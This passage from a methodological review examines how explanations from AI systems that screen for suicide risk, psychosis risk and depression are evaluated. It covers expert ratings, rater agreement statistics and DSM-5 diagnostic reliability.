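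### From highlighted messages to risk factors

In the second stage, a language model based on Llama 3.1 assigns the highlighted messages to categories in the Suicide Risk Factors lexicon. The lexicon contains more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories, according to *SAGE* (2026), which also uses it. The categories draw on clinical instruments, including the PHQ-9 for depressive symptoms, the Columbia scale for suicidal behaviour, and the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire for feeling like a burden to others.

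In the invented chat, A might fall under hopelessness, B under loneliness and C under suicide plans. A language model is also less likely than a list of phrases to misclassify a negated statement such as "I don't feel hopeless any more".

Munz and colleagues compared the categories with experts' annotations using F1 and IoU, and report that the Llama stage improved both. If an expert lists hopelessness, loneliness and a suicide plan, and the model lists hopelessness, loneliness and being a burden, they share two of four categories, so IoU is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. The scores would be the same if the model had found the plan and missed the loneliness, so separate results for each category would be more useful to a counsellor.

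Agreement with experts here shows that the language model labels a message as they do, not that the classifier reacted to the risk factor. The classifier may have responded to "decided" or "do it" in any context, even a chat about changing jobs, and the Llama stage would still correctly label message C as a plan. The faithfulness test covers only the choice of messages.

A simpler design avoids that gap. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* describes a model for crisis chats that combines a psychological lexicon with logistic regression. The risk factors are the model's inputs and each has a visible weight, so explaining its predictions doesn't require a second model. However, the classifier can use only what the lexicon captures. A history of suicide attempts and hopelessness were the strongest predictors for both men and women, while loneliness predicted risk only among women.

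### What the counsellors rated

In the third test, hotline counsellors rated the explanations. They found explanations that included the risk factors more helpful, easier to understand and no more mentally demanding to use. This matters on a crisis line because counsellors read while replying to someone in distress, and even an accurate explanation will go unread if it takes too long to absorb. The finding about effort needs the most caution because the abstract does not give the number of counsellors, and a small study can easily miss a moderate increase.

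These ratings measure acceptability. A counsellor may find "hopelessness" more helpful than a highlighted message because the term is familiar, whether or not it leads to a better decision about the caller. In the Hangzhou results, clear wording accompanied wrong predictions as well as right ones, so making explanations easier to understand could also make errors easier to accept. Rating the explanations separately for correct alerts, false alarms and missed callers would show whether the added risk factors also help counsellors notice when the classifier is wrong.

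## Psychosis risk: 28 clinical experts compare explanation formats

Counsellors' ratings were one of three tests of the hotline system. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used clinical experts' ratings as its main test, to compare seven ways of displaying an explanation. The 28 experts rated displays of single words 2.18 or 2.50 out of 5 on average, and displays containing whole sentences between 4.08 and 4.32.

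The CHiRPE software reads transcripts of the PSYCHS, an interview clinicians use to find people at high risk of psychosis. These people have milder forms of symptoms such as suspiciousness, and early treatment may delay or prevent psychosis. The 943 transcripts came from 581 people aged 12 to 30, at 24 sites of an international study. Trained research assistants had classed 83.6% as high-risk and the rest as healthy controls.

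### One answer about guilt, step by step

The PSYCHS interview covers 15 symptom domains in a fixed order, and Fong and colleagues take their main example from the "ideas of guilt" domain. The software finds this part of a transcript by matching the interviewer's words to the standard questions. Two people also divided 50 transcripts by hand. The software's F1 score against their divisions was 0.82, so some answers end up under the wrong symptom.

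A language model, Mistral-7B, then summarises each part in the third person. In the example, the interviewee said of a past problem that "it affects little things in life". In the summary, the interviewee admits to "constantly dwelling on past problems", which "significantly impact their daily life". The summary sounds more serious than the quotation, although the interviewee's other answers may have justified the stronger wording.

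A BERT-family classifier labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the whole interview gets the majority label. SHAP then scores the words of each summary.

The highlighted text is therefore Mistral's summary, not the patient's words. If "significantly" gets a high score, the highlight may accurately show what influenced the classifier even though the patient never said anything so strong. A clinician marking the transcript could not have marked that word. One of the experts was unsure whether the system had received "a full transcript or only the case summary", and anyone using these highlights as evidence about a patient would need to know which it was.

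SHAP explains the separate summaries, not the vote, so its explanation can also conflict with the final label. Suppose the classifier gives six summaries a 0.95 probability of high risk and the other nine 0.40. The average is 0.62, but the vote is nine to six for "healthy". A chart of the symptoms could then show six long bars pointing to high risk next to a final label of "healthy".

All three versions of the classifier were right on more than 90% of the test transcripts. The published scores imply that 140 of these 171 transcripts were high-risk, so a program that always answered "high-risk" would have been right on 82%. They also imply that the baseline models, which scored 80% to 84%, were tested on a different set, with 48 healthy controls among 174 transcripts. This makes it hard to say how much the new steps helped. Two versions had identical accuracy, but one wrongly flagged 4 of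 the 31 healthy controls and the other flagged 13.

### The seven displays and their scores

| Display | What the expert sees | Average rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Word chart | Bars for the words with the largest SHAP scores | 2.18 |
| Heatmap | Text with words shaded by their scores | 2.50 |
| Symptom chart | A bar for each symptom domain, averaging its scores | 3.71 |
| Key sentence | The summary sentence with the highest average score | 4.25 |
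| Narrative | A short paragraph about one symptom, with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart and narrative | Both of these together | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | One paragraph for each of several symptoms | 4.21 |

The first two are standard SHAP displays. Fong and colleagues developed the symptom chart, key sentence and narrative in consultation with clinicians.

A second language model, Qwen3-4B, writes the narratives. It receives the key sentence and the sentences on either side, rewrites them for a clinician, and picks a quotation of the patient's own words from the transcript to illustrate the symptom. The classifier never read those words, and the neighbouring sentences may also have had little influence on it. An automatic check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. The experts could not check for such errors against the transcript because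 the questionnaire did not include it.

The seven displays differed significantly in an analysis of variance. In follow-up comparisons, each of the four displays with sentences scored higher than both standard ones, and the four did not differ significantly from one another. Fong and colleagues report no such comparison for the symptom chart. In their abstract, they single out the combination of graph and text as especially popular, but it scored only 0.07 higher than the key sentence, a total of two points across 28 experts.

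The experts also agreed less than the averages suggest. If Fong and colleagues calculated their test statistic (F = 26.5) in the usual way, the intraclass correlation for a single expert is about 0.48, leaving out differences in how strictly the experts rated. Roughly half of the remaining variation therefore came from individual preferences and error.

Five experts answered two further questions about whether each display matched their clinical reasoning and intuition, using a seven-point scale. The word chart averaged 2.0 and 1.8, and the chart with a narrative averaged 6.0 and 6.2. With only five people, changing one answer by one point moves an average by 0.2, so these answers support only the large difference between the two displays.

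### Who the experts were

The 28 experts included psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants. Fong and colleagues do not say how many of each took part, how they recruited the experts, or whether any of the clinicians who helped design the new displays were among the 28. If any were, they rated their own ideas, and nobody can remove their answers because the questionnaire was anonymous.

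The questionnaire may have encouraged high ratings. It described the project as "very exciting", mentioned accuracy above 90%, and invited respondents to join the paper as clinical advisers. It also made clear that the team had designed different displays, and it listed the two standard ones first. These influences could easily explain small differences, but probably not the gap of nearly two points between single words and sentences.

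Of the experts' 20 comments, six favoured combining graphs with text, four asked for something more concise, and three wanted a structured table of symptoms. One respondent asked for the tenacity, distress, interference and frequency of every symptom, which is information about the patient's illness that a SHAP score doesn't contain.

### What a preference can show

Experts answered a questionnaire about whether they understood why the classifier had made its decision. Their answers measure whether they felt they understood, and a well-written paragraph can produce that feeling even if it misrepresents the classifier. A stricter test would be to show experts an explanation, change the summary, and ask them to predict whether the label would change.

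The experts did not mark any transcripts, so the ratings cannot show whether they would have chosen the sentence about guilt. They also made no decisions about patients. Format preference is a valid outcome to measure when choosing a screen layout, but it is separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

People may prefer one explanation method over another because of how it is presented. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that medical students and members of the public said they understood a method called Occlusion-1 better than SHAP. But the advantage was clear only when Occlusion-1 was shown as text and SHAP as a chart.

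The best argument for studying clinicians' preferences is that a display nobody can read is useless, even if it is faithful. Kandala, Moharir and colleagues (2025) argue that SHAP and LIME produce technically faithful output that clinicians in mental-health screening can't act on, and call this a problem of translation. A clinician who can't interpret a list of words won't notice when the classifier has relied on the wrong ones.

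This is a good reason to reject the word chart, but not to accept a replacement just because it is readable. The key sentence answers most of the objection, and on this evidence it is a better choice than the narratives. Its rating was not significantly different from theirs, and it comes directly from the text the classifier read, without being rewritten by a second model.

SHAP charts can also work when their labels mean something to clinicians. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular clinicians liked bars labelled with clinical measurements such as NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. One said the top-ranked measurement "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This clinician was praising the chart's plausibility, which suggests that clinicians may like a chart less when it reveals unexpected behaviour in a classifier.

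Two studies of decisions show why an explanation format's popularity is not enough reason to choose it. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only SHAP. Greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is good. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation, and the written ones led them to rely too much on the AI. All four of CHiRPE's top-rated displays contain written text.

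### A plan for rating written explanations

*PIFU*, a 2025 workshop paper by Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang, aims to measure more than clinicians' preferences. In its protocol, 12 psychologists and psychiatrists rate 200 language-model explanations of posts about depression and anxiety. The paper contributes the method but reports no ratings.

Each clinician scores an explanation from 1 to 5 for consistency with the post, reliability of the evidence, and professionalism. Clinical training could affect these scores. For example, one sample explanation treats a six-word post about overthinking as a sign of major depression, and a clinician may well consider that too little evidence.

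The protocol combines the scores into plausibility, informativeness and utility. For a post with C explanations, with reliability scores β and professionalism scores γ:

plausibility = (1/C) × (sum of β ⊕ sum of γ) / (sum of β × γ)

Priyadarshana and colleagues do not define the symbol ⊕. If it means addition, the measure gives better explanations lower scores. Two explanations with full marks of 5 would score (10 + 10) / 50 / 2, or 0.2, while two with the lowest marks would score (2 + 2) / 2 / 2, or 1. Informativeness has the same form, with consistency in place of professionalism.

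The utility score is a similar ratio multiplied by the similarity between the explanation and the clinician's written feedback. But a clinician who writes "this is not rumination" about an explanation that mentions rumination is disagreeing in similar language, so the criticism could raise the score.

Priyadarshana and colleagues rightly leave human judgement out of their faithfulness measure. They say it concerns whether an explanation predicts the model's decision, but their formula instead tests whether adding the explanation to the input changes how much each input feature matters to the classifier. It calls the explanation faithful if the scores with and without it are close. A sentence about the weather would therefore pass if the classifier ignored it, and an explanation that the classifier used could fail because it would change the scores.

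### Trust in a detector of suicidal thoughts

Explanations can also help by making professionals more doubtful. *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals* (De Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in Boamente, a system that screens Brazilian Portuguese texts typed on smartphones for suicidal thoughts. Professionals trusted the system too much without explanations and were more critical of its predictions with them. The quality of the explanations and reports of misclassification also affected trust. An educational session had no significant effect, but the study was exploratory, so this is weak evidence against training.

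As with the ratings of the hotline explanations, the important question is whether professionals doubt the wrong predictions more than the right ones. An overall trust score measures neither this nor how much trust the system deserves. *Explorando Métodos de Aprendizado Semi-supervisionado e Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (Azevedo, 2025) reports that the original classifier was 95.6% accurate. But the classifier's creators had dropped the tweets on which three psychologists disagreed, keeping 3,788 of 5,699, so professionals who expect more errors on ordinary messages are probably right.

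Azevedo also had a psychologist, a linguist and a computer scientist score three language models' explanations of ten texts. They rated LLaMA 3.1's explanations the clearest and most coherent. As a classifier, LLaMA was right on only 76% of texts, compared with about 71% for answering "no" every time. The best classifier, Qwen 2.5, reached 96%. Like the prompted models in the 2024 suicide-risk competition, LLaMA was explaining labels it had been given, so the experts' ratings did not measure how well it could detect suicidal thoughts itself.

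*Boamente* (2022) describes a system that deletes each text after classifying it and shows professionals only the results. Professionals therefore have more need of explanations, since they have no text to check a result against. But explanations are also harder to provide, because a highlight would show some of the private words that the system is supposed to delete.

### Hospital doctors who disagreed about explanations

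Outside psychiatry, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors rate the same explanation alike. The software used test results and other structured data to predict whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Ten doctors worked in five pairs, each with one specialist in infectious diseases and one in emergency medicine. Each pair independently rated explanations for ten cases, scoring each explanation from 1 to 6 on how understandable it was and how much it helped with the decision.

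No pair of doctors reached a weighted kappa of 0.4 for any of the three explanation methods. The doctors could still have had settled preferences. If one doctor gave every SHAP chart a 5 and a colleague gave every one a 6, both would clearly like the charts, but their weighted kappa would be 0. SHAP was the favourite overall, although it received 72% of the infectious-disease specialists' choices and only 44% of the emergency doctors'. Each kappa is also very uncertain because each pair rated only ten cases.

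The doctors liked the explanations but still accepted most of the wrong predictions. They agreed with 86% of all predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. "Wrong" here means different from what the hospital decided during the pandemic, and some of these cases were probably borderline. The doctors saw all three explanations before answering, so the result can't show which one, if any, misled them.

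Bergomi and colleagues collected ratings on several cases, so they could separate a general liking for a format from agreement about individual explanations. But CHiRPE's experts apparently saw only one example of each display. A high score for the narrative might partly reflect a well-chosen example, and the experts might disagree about which narratives were good if they read ten.

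## High approval with low agreement: clinicians rate a depression system's reasoning

For *DepressionAgent*, five psychiatrists (two junior and three senior) rated the explanations for the same 30 cases. More than 80% of the ratings were at or above the middle of the scale, but the psychiatrists hardly agreed on which explanations were better.

### What the psychiatrists saw

The cases were YouTube video diaries. The system lists evidence from the transcript, the voice and the picture separately. One language model is then prompted to argue that the evidence points to depression, a second to find explanations other than depression, and a third to decide. The system does this once for the words and once for voice and picture together, then compares the two conclusions. If it rates the speaker as low-risk, it checks the whole transcript again for anything it missed.

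In one published example, a speaker complains of low mood and poor sleep around exam time but keeps studying and seeing people. The speaker's voice has some worrying features, but they make eye contact and their facial expressions vary. The system concludes that this looks more like exam stress than depression.

The psychiatrists read these intermediate steps without knowing the dataset's label for the speaker. They scored each case from 1 to 5 on how relevant the evidence was, how coherent the reasoning was, and how much the output would help someone review the case.

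| | Evidence relevance | Reasoning coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Ratings above the mid-point | 62% | 68% |
| Ratings at the mid-point | 19% | 14% |
| Ratings below the mid-point | 19% | 18% |
| ICC | 0.067 | 0.289 |

The paper doesn't specify which ICC belongs to which question, so the table assumes they follow the order of the questions. It doesn't give the type of ICC or any confidence intervals either. If these are ordinary single-rater figures, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.04 to 0.24 and from 0.14 to 0.48. The first interval includes zero, so agreement on the relevance of the evidence may have been no better than chance.

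The headline figures of 81% and 82% include scores of exactly 3, which is the mid-point of the scale and hardly shows approval. Someone scoring at random would give 3 or higher 60% of the time. Clinical usefulness averaged only 3.21.

The psychiatrists also judged whether particular steps were reasonable. At least half of them approved the comparison of words with behaviour in 9 of 10 cases, and the rereading of the transcript in 11 of 12. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.161 for the first step and 0.180 for the second.

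### How a majority can approve everything

High approval and low agreement can occur together. In an invented set of ratings, for example, five clinicians score five explanations, and each dislikes a different one.

| Explanation | A | B | C | D | E | Scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
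| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 of 5 |

A large majority of the clinicians approves each explanation, yet the ICC is −0.25. If all five clinicians had given their score of 2 to explanation 5, 80% of scores would still reach the mid-point and the ICC would be 1, but the majority would approve only four of the five explanations. Scattered objections therefore produce a better majority result than shared ones, although a developer can learn much more about what to fix from shared objections.

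Majority voting also raises the approval rate. If five clinicians each approved a random 75% of a system's steps, a majority would approve about 90% of them. *DepressionAgent* reports similar rates, 9 of 10 and 11 of 12, which are compatible with each psychiatrist rejecting a quarter of the steps. These rates are also imprecise because there are so few cases, and the exact 95% interval for 9 of 10 runs from 56% to nearly 100%.

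### Personal taste or uniformly good explanations

The low ICCs may mean that the verdicts reflect the psychiatrists' personal taste more than the quality of the explanations. One psychiatrist may want several symptoms before calling evidence relevant, while another accepts a single telling remark.

The low agreement could instead mean that nearly all the explanations were about equally good, which keeps an ICC low even when the raters' scores are close together. Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, makes this argument about an app that rewrites medical notes for patients. Fifteen reviewers, including doctors, a pharmacist and four medical writers, scored the same ten explanations. Average scores ranged from 4.37 to 4.53 out of 5, and the ICCs were low. Lamb attributes the low ICCs to the lack of variation between the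 explanations "rather than rater inconsistency".

That is only partly convincing. The ten explanations may well have been similar in quality, but individual scores had standard deviations of 0.77 to 0.97. If differences between the explanations caused little of that spread, most of it must have come from differences between reviewers and inconsistency in each reviewer's own scoring.

The problem is clearer in the reviewers' safety verdicts, 19 of which, out of 150, flagged a possible concern. Lamb reports substantial agreement on these verdicts, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.72, but the published counts give a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.01. The flags were spread over nine of the ten explanations, much as random flags would be. One explanation, about falls, received five flags, but at least one of the ten would receive five or more about 29% of the time if all 15 reviewers flagged explanations at random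 at the same overall rate.

Uniform quality explains even less of the low agreement in *DepressionAgent*, because nearly one in five ratings fell below the mid-point. The published figures imply a standard deviation of at least one point for evidence relevance. With an ICC of 0.067, the underlying differences between cases would have a standard deviation of less than half a point. The cases may have been similar, but the psychiatrists still disagreed considerably about them.

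The psychiatrists' written comments also suggest that some explanations were worse than others. The system treated a general statement about suicide risk as the speaker's own experience, mistook the lyrics of background music for speech, and took a complaint about uncomfortable bedding as a sign of a lasting sleep problem. If all five psychiatrists had noticed such errors and cared about them, their scores for those cases should have fallen together. Since agreement was low, either the errors were rare, or only some of the psychiatrists noticed them or lowered their scores for them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 cases had errors.

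Three kinds of data would help separate the two readings:

- **The full table of scores.** This would show how much of the variation came from the cases, how much from some psychiatrists being stricter, and how much was left over. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, recommends analysing such patterns of disagreement and reporting confidence intervals.
- **Repeat ratings.** If a psychiatrist scores the same case alike a month later but still differs from a colleague, the two probably hold different standards. If the psychiatrist's own scores change, much of the disagreement is noise. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), people who labelled tweets twice agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset but one, which had many poor-quality labels.
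- **Planted errors.** Researchers could replace the evidence in some cases with evidence from another speaker. If all the psychiatrists gave those cases low scores, the ICC would rise, and uniform quality would be a good explanation for the original result. If they still disagreed, it would not.

*DepressionAgent* appropriately treats the majority results as a description of how plausible the reasoning seemed, not as a strong expert consensus. It also states that the evaluation does not establish clinical validity.

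### Psychiatrists rate AI replies to people in distress

Low agreement also occurs with other systems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They were rating replies to users rather than explanations of a prediction, but the task was similar. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. They then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

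Single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. The two ICCs for *DepressionAgent* are close to the ends of this range. The study that reported the range had 360 items, so its estimates are much more precise than those for *DepressionAgent*. For example, its interval for boundaries and disclaimers is 0.051 to 0.123.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient if it could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Psychiatrist C wanted replies to take account of culture and how little the model knows about the user's life.

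Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries because they did not explicitly remind the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which further training could not reconcile.

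The interviews make this plausible, but the scoring guide may also have lowered agreement. A 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and also stray into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 is for replies that state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care when needed. No score clearly fits a reply that recommends a professional but never mentions being an AI. C and A could agree completely about what such a reply contains and still give it a 2 and a 4. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have raised agreement, leaving only the real dispute over how much a disclaimer matters.

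The printed guide also conflicts with Jafari and colleagues' claim that C saw the most potential for harm. They base the claim on C's average scores on the two harm scales, which were the highest of the three raters' at 4.73 and 4.78, but a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content. If C followed the guide, C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, and the description of C as consistently severe is wrong. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little room for variation, which may be one reason for the low ICCs on harm.

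The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so it's unknown how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. The study shows that their standards differed, especially on boundaries, but it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was principled and how much came from inconsistent rating.

### Two clinicians diagnose the same patient

Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses, even though they have written criteria and can question the patient. The field trials for DSM-5, the diagnostic manual published in 2013, tested this at 11 academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, using their usual methods and a computerised symptom checklist. Neither knew the patient's earlier diagnosis.

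| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression (proposed) | 0.00 |

Jafari and colleagues give the range as 0.20 to 0.78, but three of the 23 results were below 0.20. Kappa for major depression also varied by place, from 0.13 at one adult site to 0.42 at another.

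The figure is low partly because many patients have several problems at once. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and the other thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that the criteria for major depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

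Before the results of the DSM-5 trials came out, psychiatrists disagreed about how much agreement to expect. Kraemer and colleagues, who worked on the trials, called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 realistic and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable, citing similar figures from other areas of medicine. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that the trial for an earlier edition, DSM-III, had reached 0.66. They also pointed out that researchers in one of the cited medical studies had described their own kappas of about 0.4 as poor. The DSM-5 team replied that clinicians in the DSM-III trial had chosen their own patients and that nobody had checked whether they worked independently, both of which could inflate kappa.

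The reply is a good reason to distrust the 0.66. But frequent disagreement among doctors doesn't make a kappa of 0.28 good enough for deciding who needs treatment or for testing a model.

Agreement also depends on how the diagnosis is made. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression when people answered a structured interview twice. That study covered depression at any time in a person's life, so its result is only roughly comparable with the 0.28. A standard set of questions leaves interviewers less room to differ, but the diagnosis they agree on can still be wrong.

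The psychiatrists who rated AI output had an easier task in one respect than those in the DSM-5 field trials, because a written explanation is the same for every reader. Patients may describe themselves differently from one interview to the next, and the trials used separate interviews to capture this, according to Psychiatric News. However, the raters had no equivalent of the DSM's list of symptoms for judging whether reasoning was coherent. The field trials therefore make low agreement on explanations less surprising, but they do not provide a target level of agreement.

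### Whether human agreement limits a model

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the ceiling for a model, reasoning that software cannot match clinicians better than they match each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* offers a similar hypothesis, that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue against this view in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, and cite earlier work showing that many real systems have passed the supposed limit.

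A model can agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two clinicians each label 80% of posts correctly as depressed or not, and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of posts and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A model that was always right would agree with each of them on 80%, because it would add no mistakes of its own.

A model can also match a dataset's labels more often than human raters agree with each other, by learning the habits of the group that labelled it. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes this for recordings of brain activity that doctors label normal or abnormal. Earlier studies put agreement between raters at 82% to 88%. The paper argues that this range does not limit performance on one widely used dataset, because a single team labelled it and a model can learn to replicate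 that team's judgement. Another team might still disagree with the model as often as it disagrees with the first team.

Agreement between clinicians is therefore a useful comparison for a model but a poor upper limit. If two clinicians agree with a kappa of 0.28, a model that reaches 0.28 against one of them has matched a low standard. Treating that score as the limit would discourage researchers from improving the labels through structured interviews or repeated assessments. A higher kappa does not show that a model is better at recognising depression unless researchers have tested it against clinicians who did not label its training data.

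### When an average hides a disagreement

Studies usually deal with disagreement between raters by averaging their ratings, which works well when the disagreement is random. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, pooled reliability rose from 0.269 for one psychiatrist to 0.525 for the average of three. If the ICCs for *DepressionAgent* refer to single raters, averaging all five would raise the ICC from 0.067 to about 0.26 for relevance and from 0.289 to about 0.67 for coherence. The average coherence score could then rank the 30 cases reasonably well, but the average relevance score would still be a poor guide.

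Averaging is harder to defend when raters hold different standards. If A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. In the scoring guide, a 3 means the reply has a partial disclaimer but is slightly too directive, which neither psychiatrist believes. A developer who trained a model to raise the average would be aiming at a standard that no one had chosen. Averaging has the same problem when two psychiatrists disagree about whether a speaker is depressed, as in the review of *DepressLLM*, because the midpoint matches neither verdict.

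Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters state their clinical approach beforehand, that researchers keep each rater's scores, and that strong disagreement lead to extra human review. Keeping the scores takes almost no effort, and anyone who needs an average can still calculate it. Extra review makes particular sense for replies about suicidal thoughts, which were among those the psychiatrists disagreed about most.

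It is less certain that the disagreements reflect schools of practice. All three psychiatrists use cognitive behavioural therapy and listed a biopsychosocial orientation, which considers biological, psychological and social causes together. Their priorities differed in the interviews, but only one psychiatrist represented each priority. Researchers would need several clinicians from each school to test whether clinicians agree more within schools than between them. *DepressionAgent* had two junior and three senior psychiatrists but does not compare the groups, so some of its disagreement could reflect experience instead.
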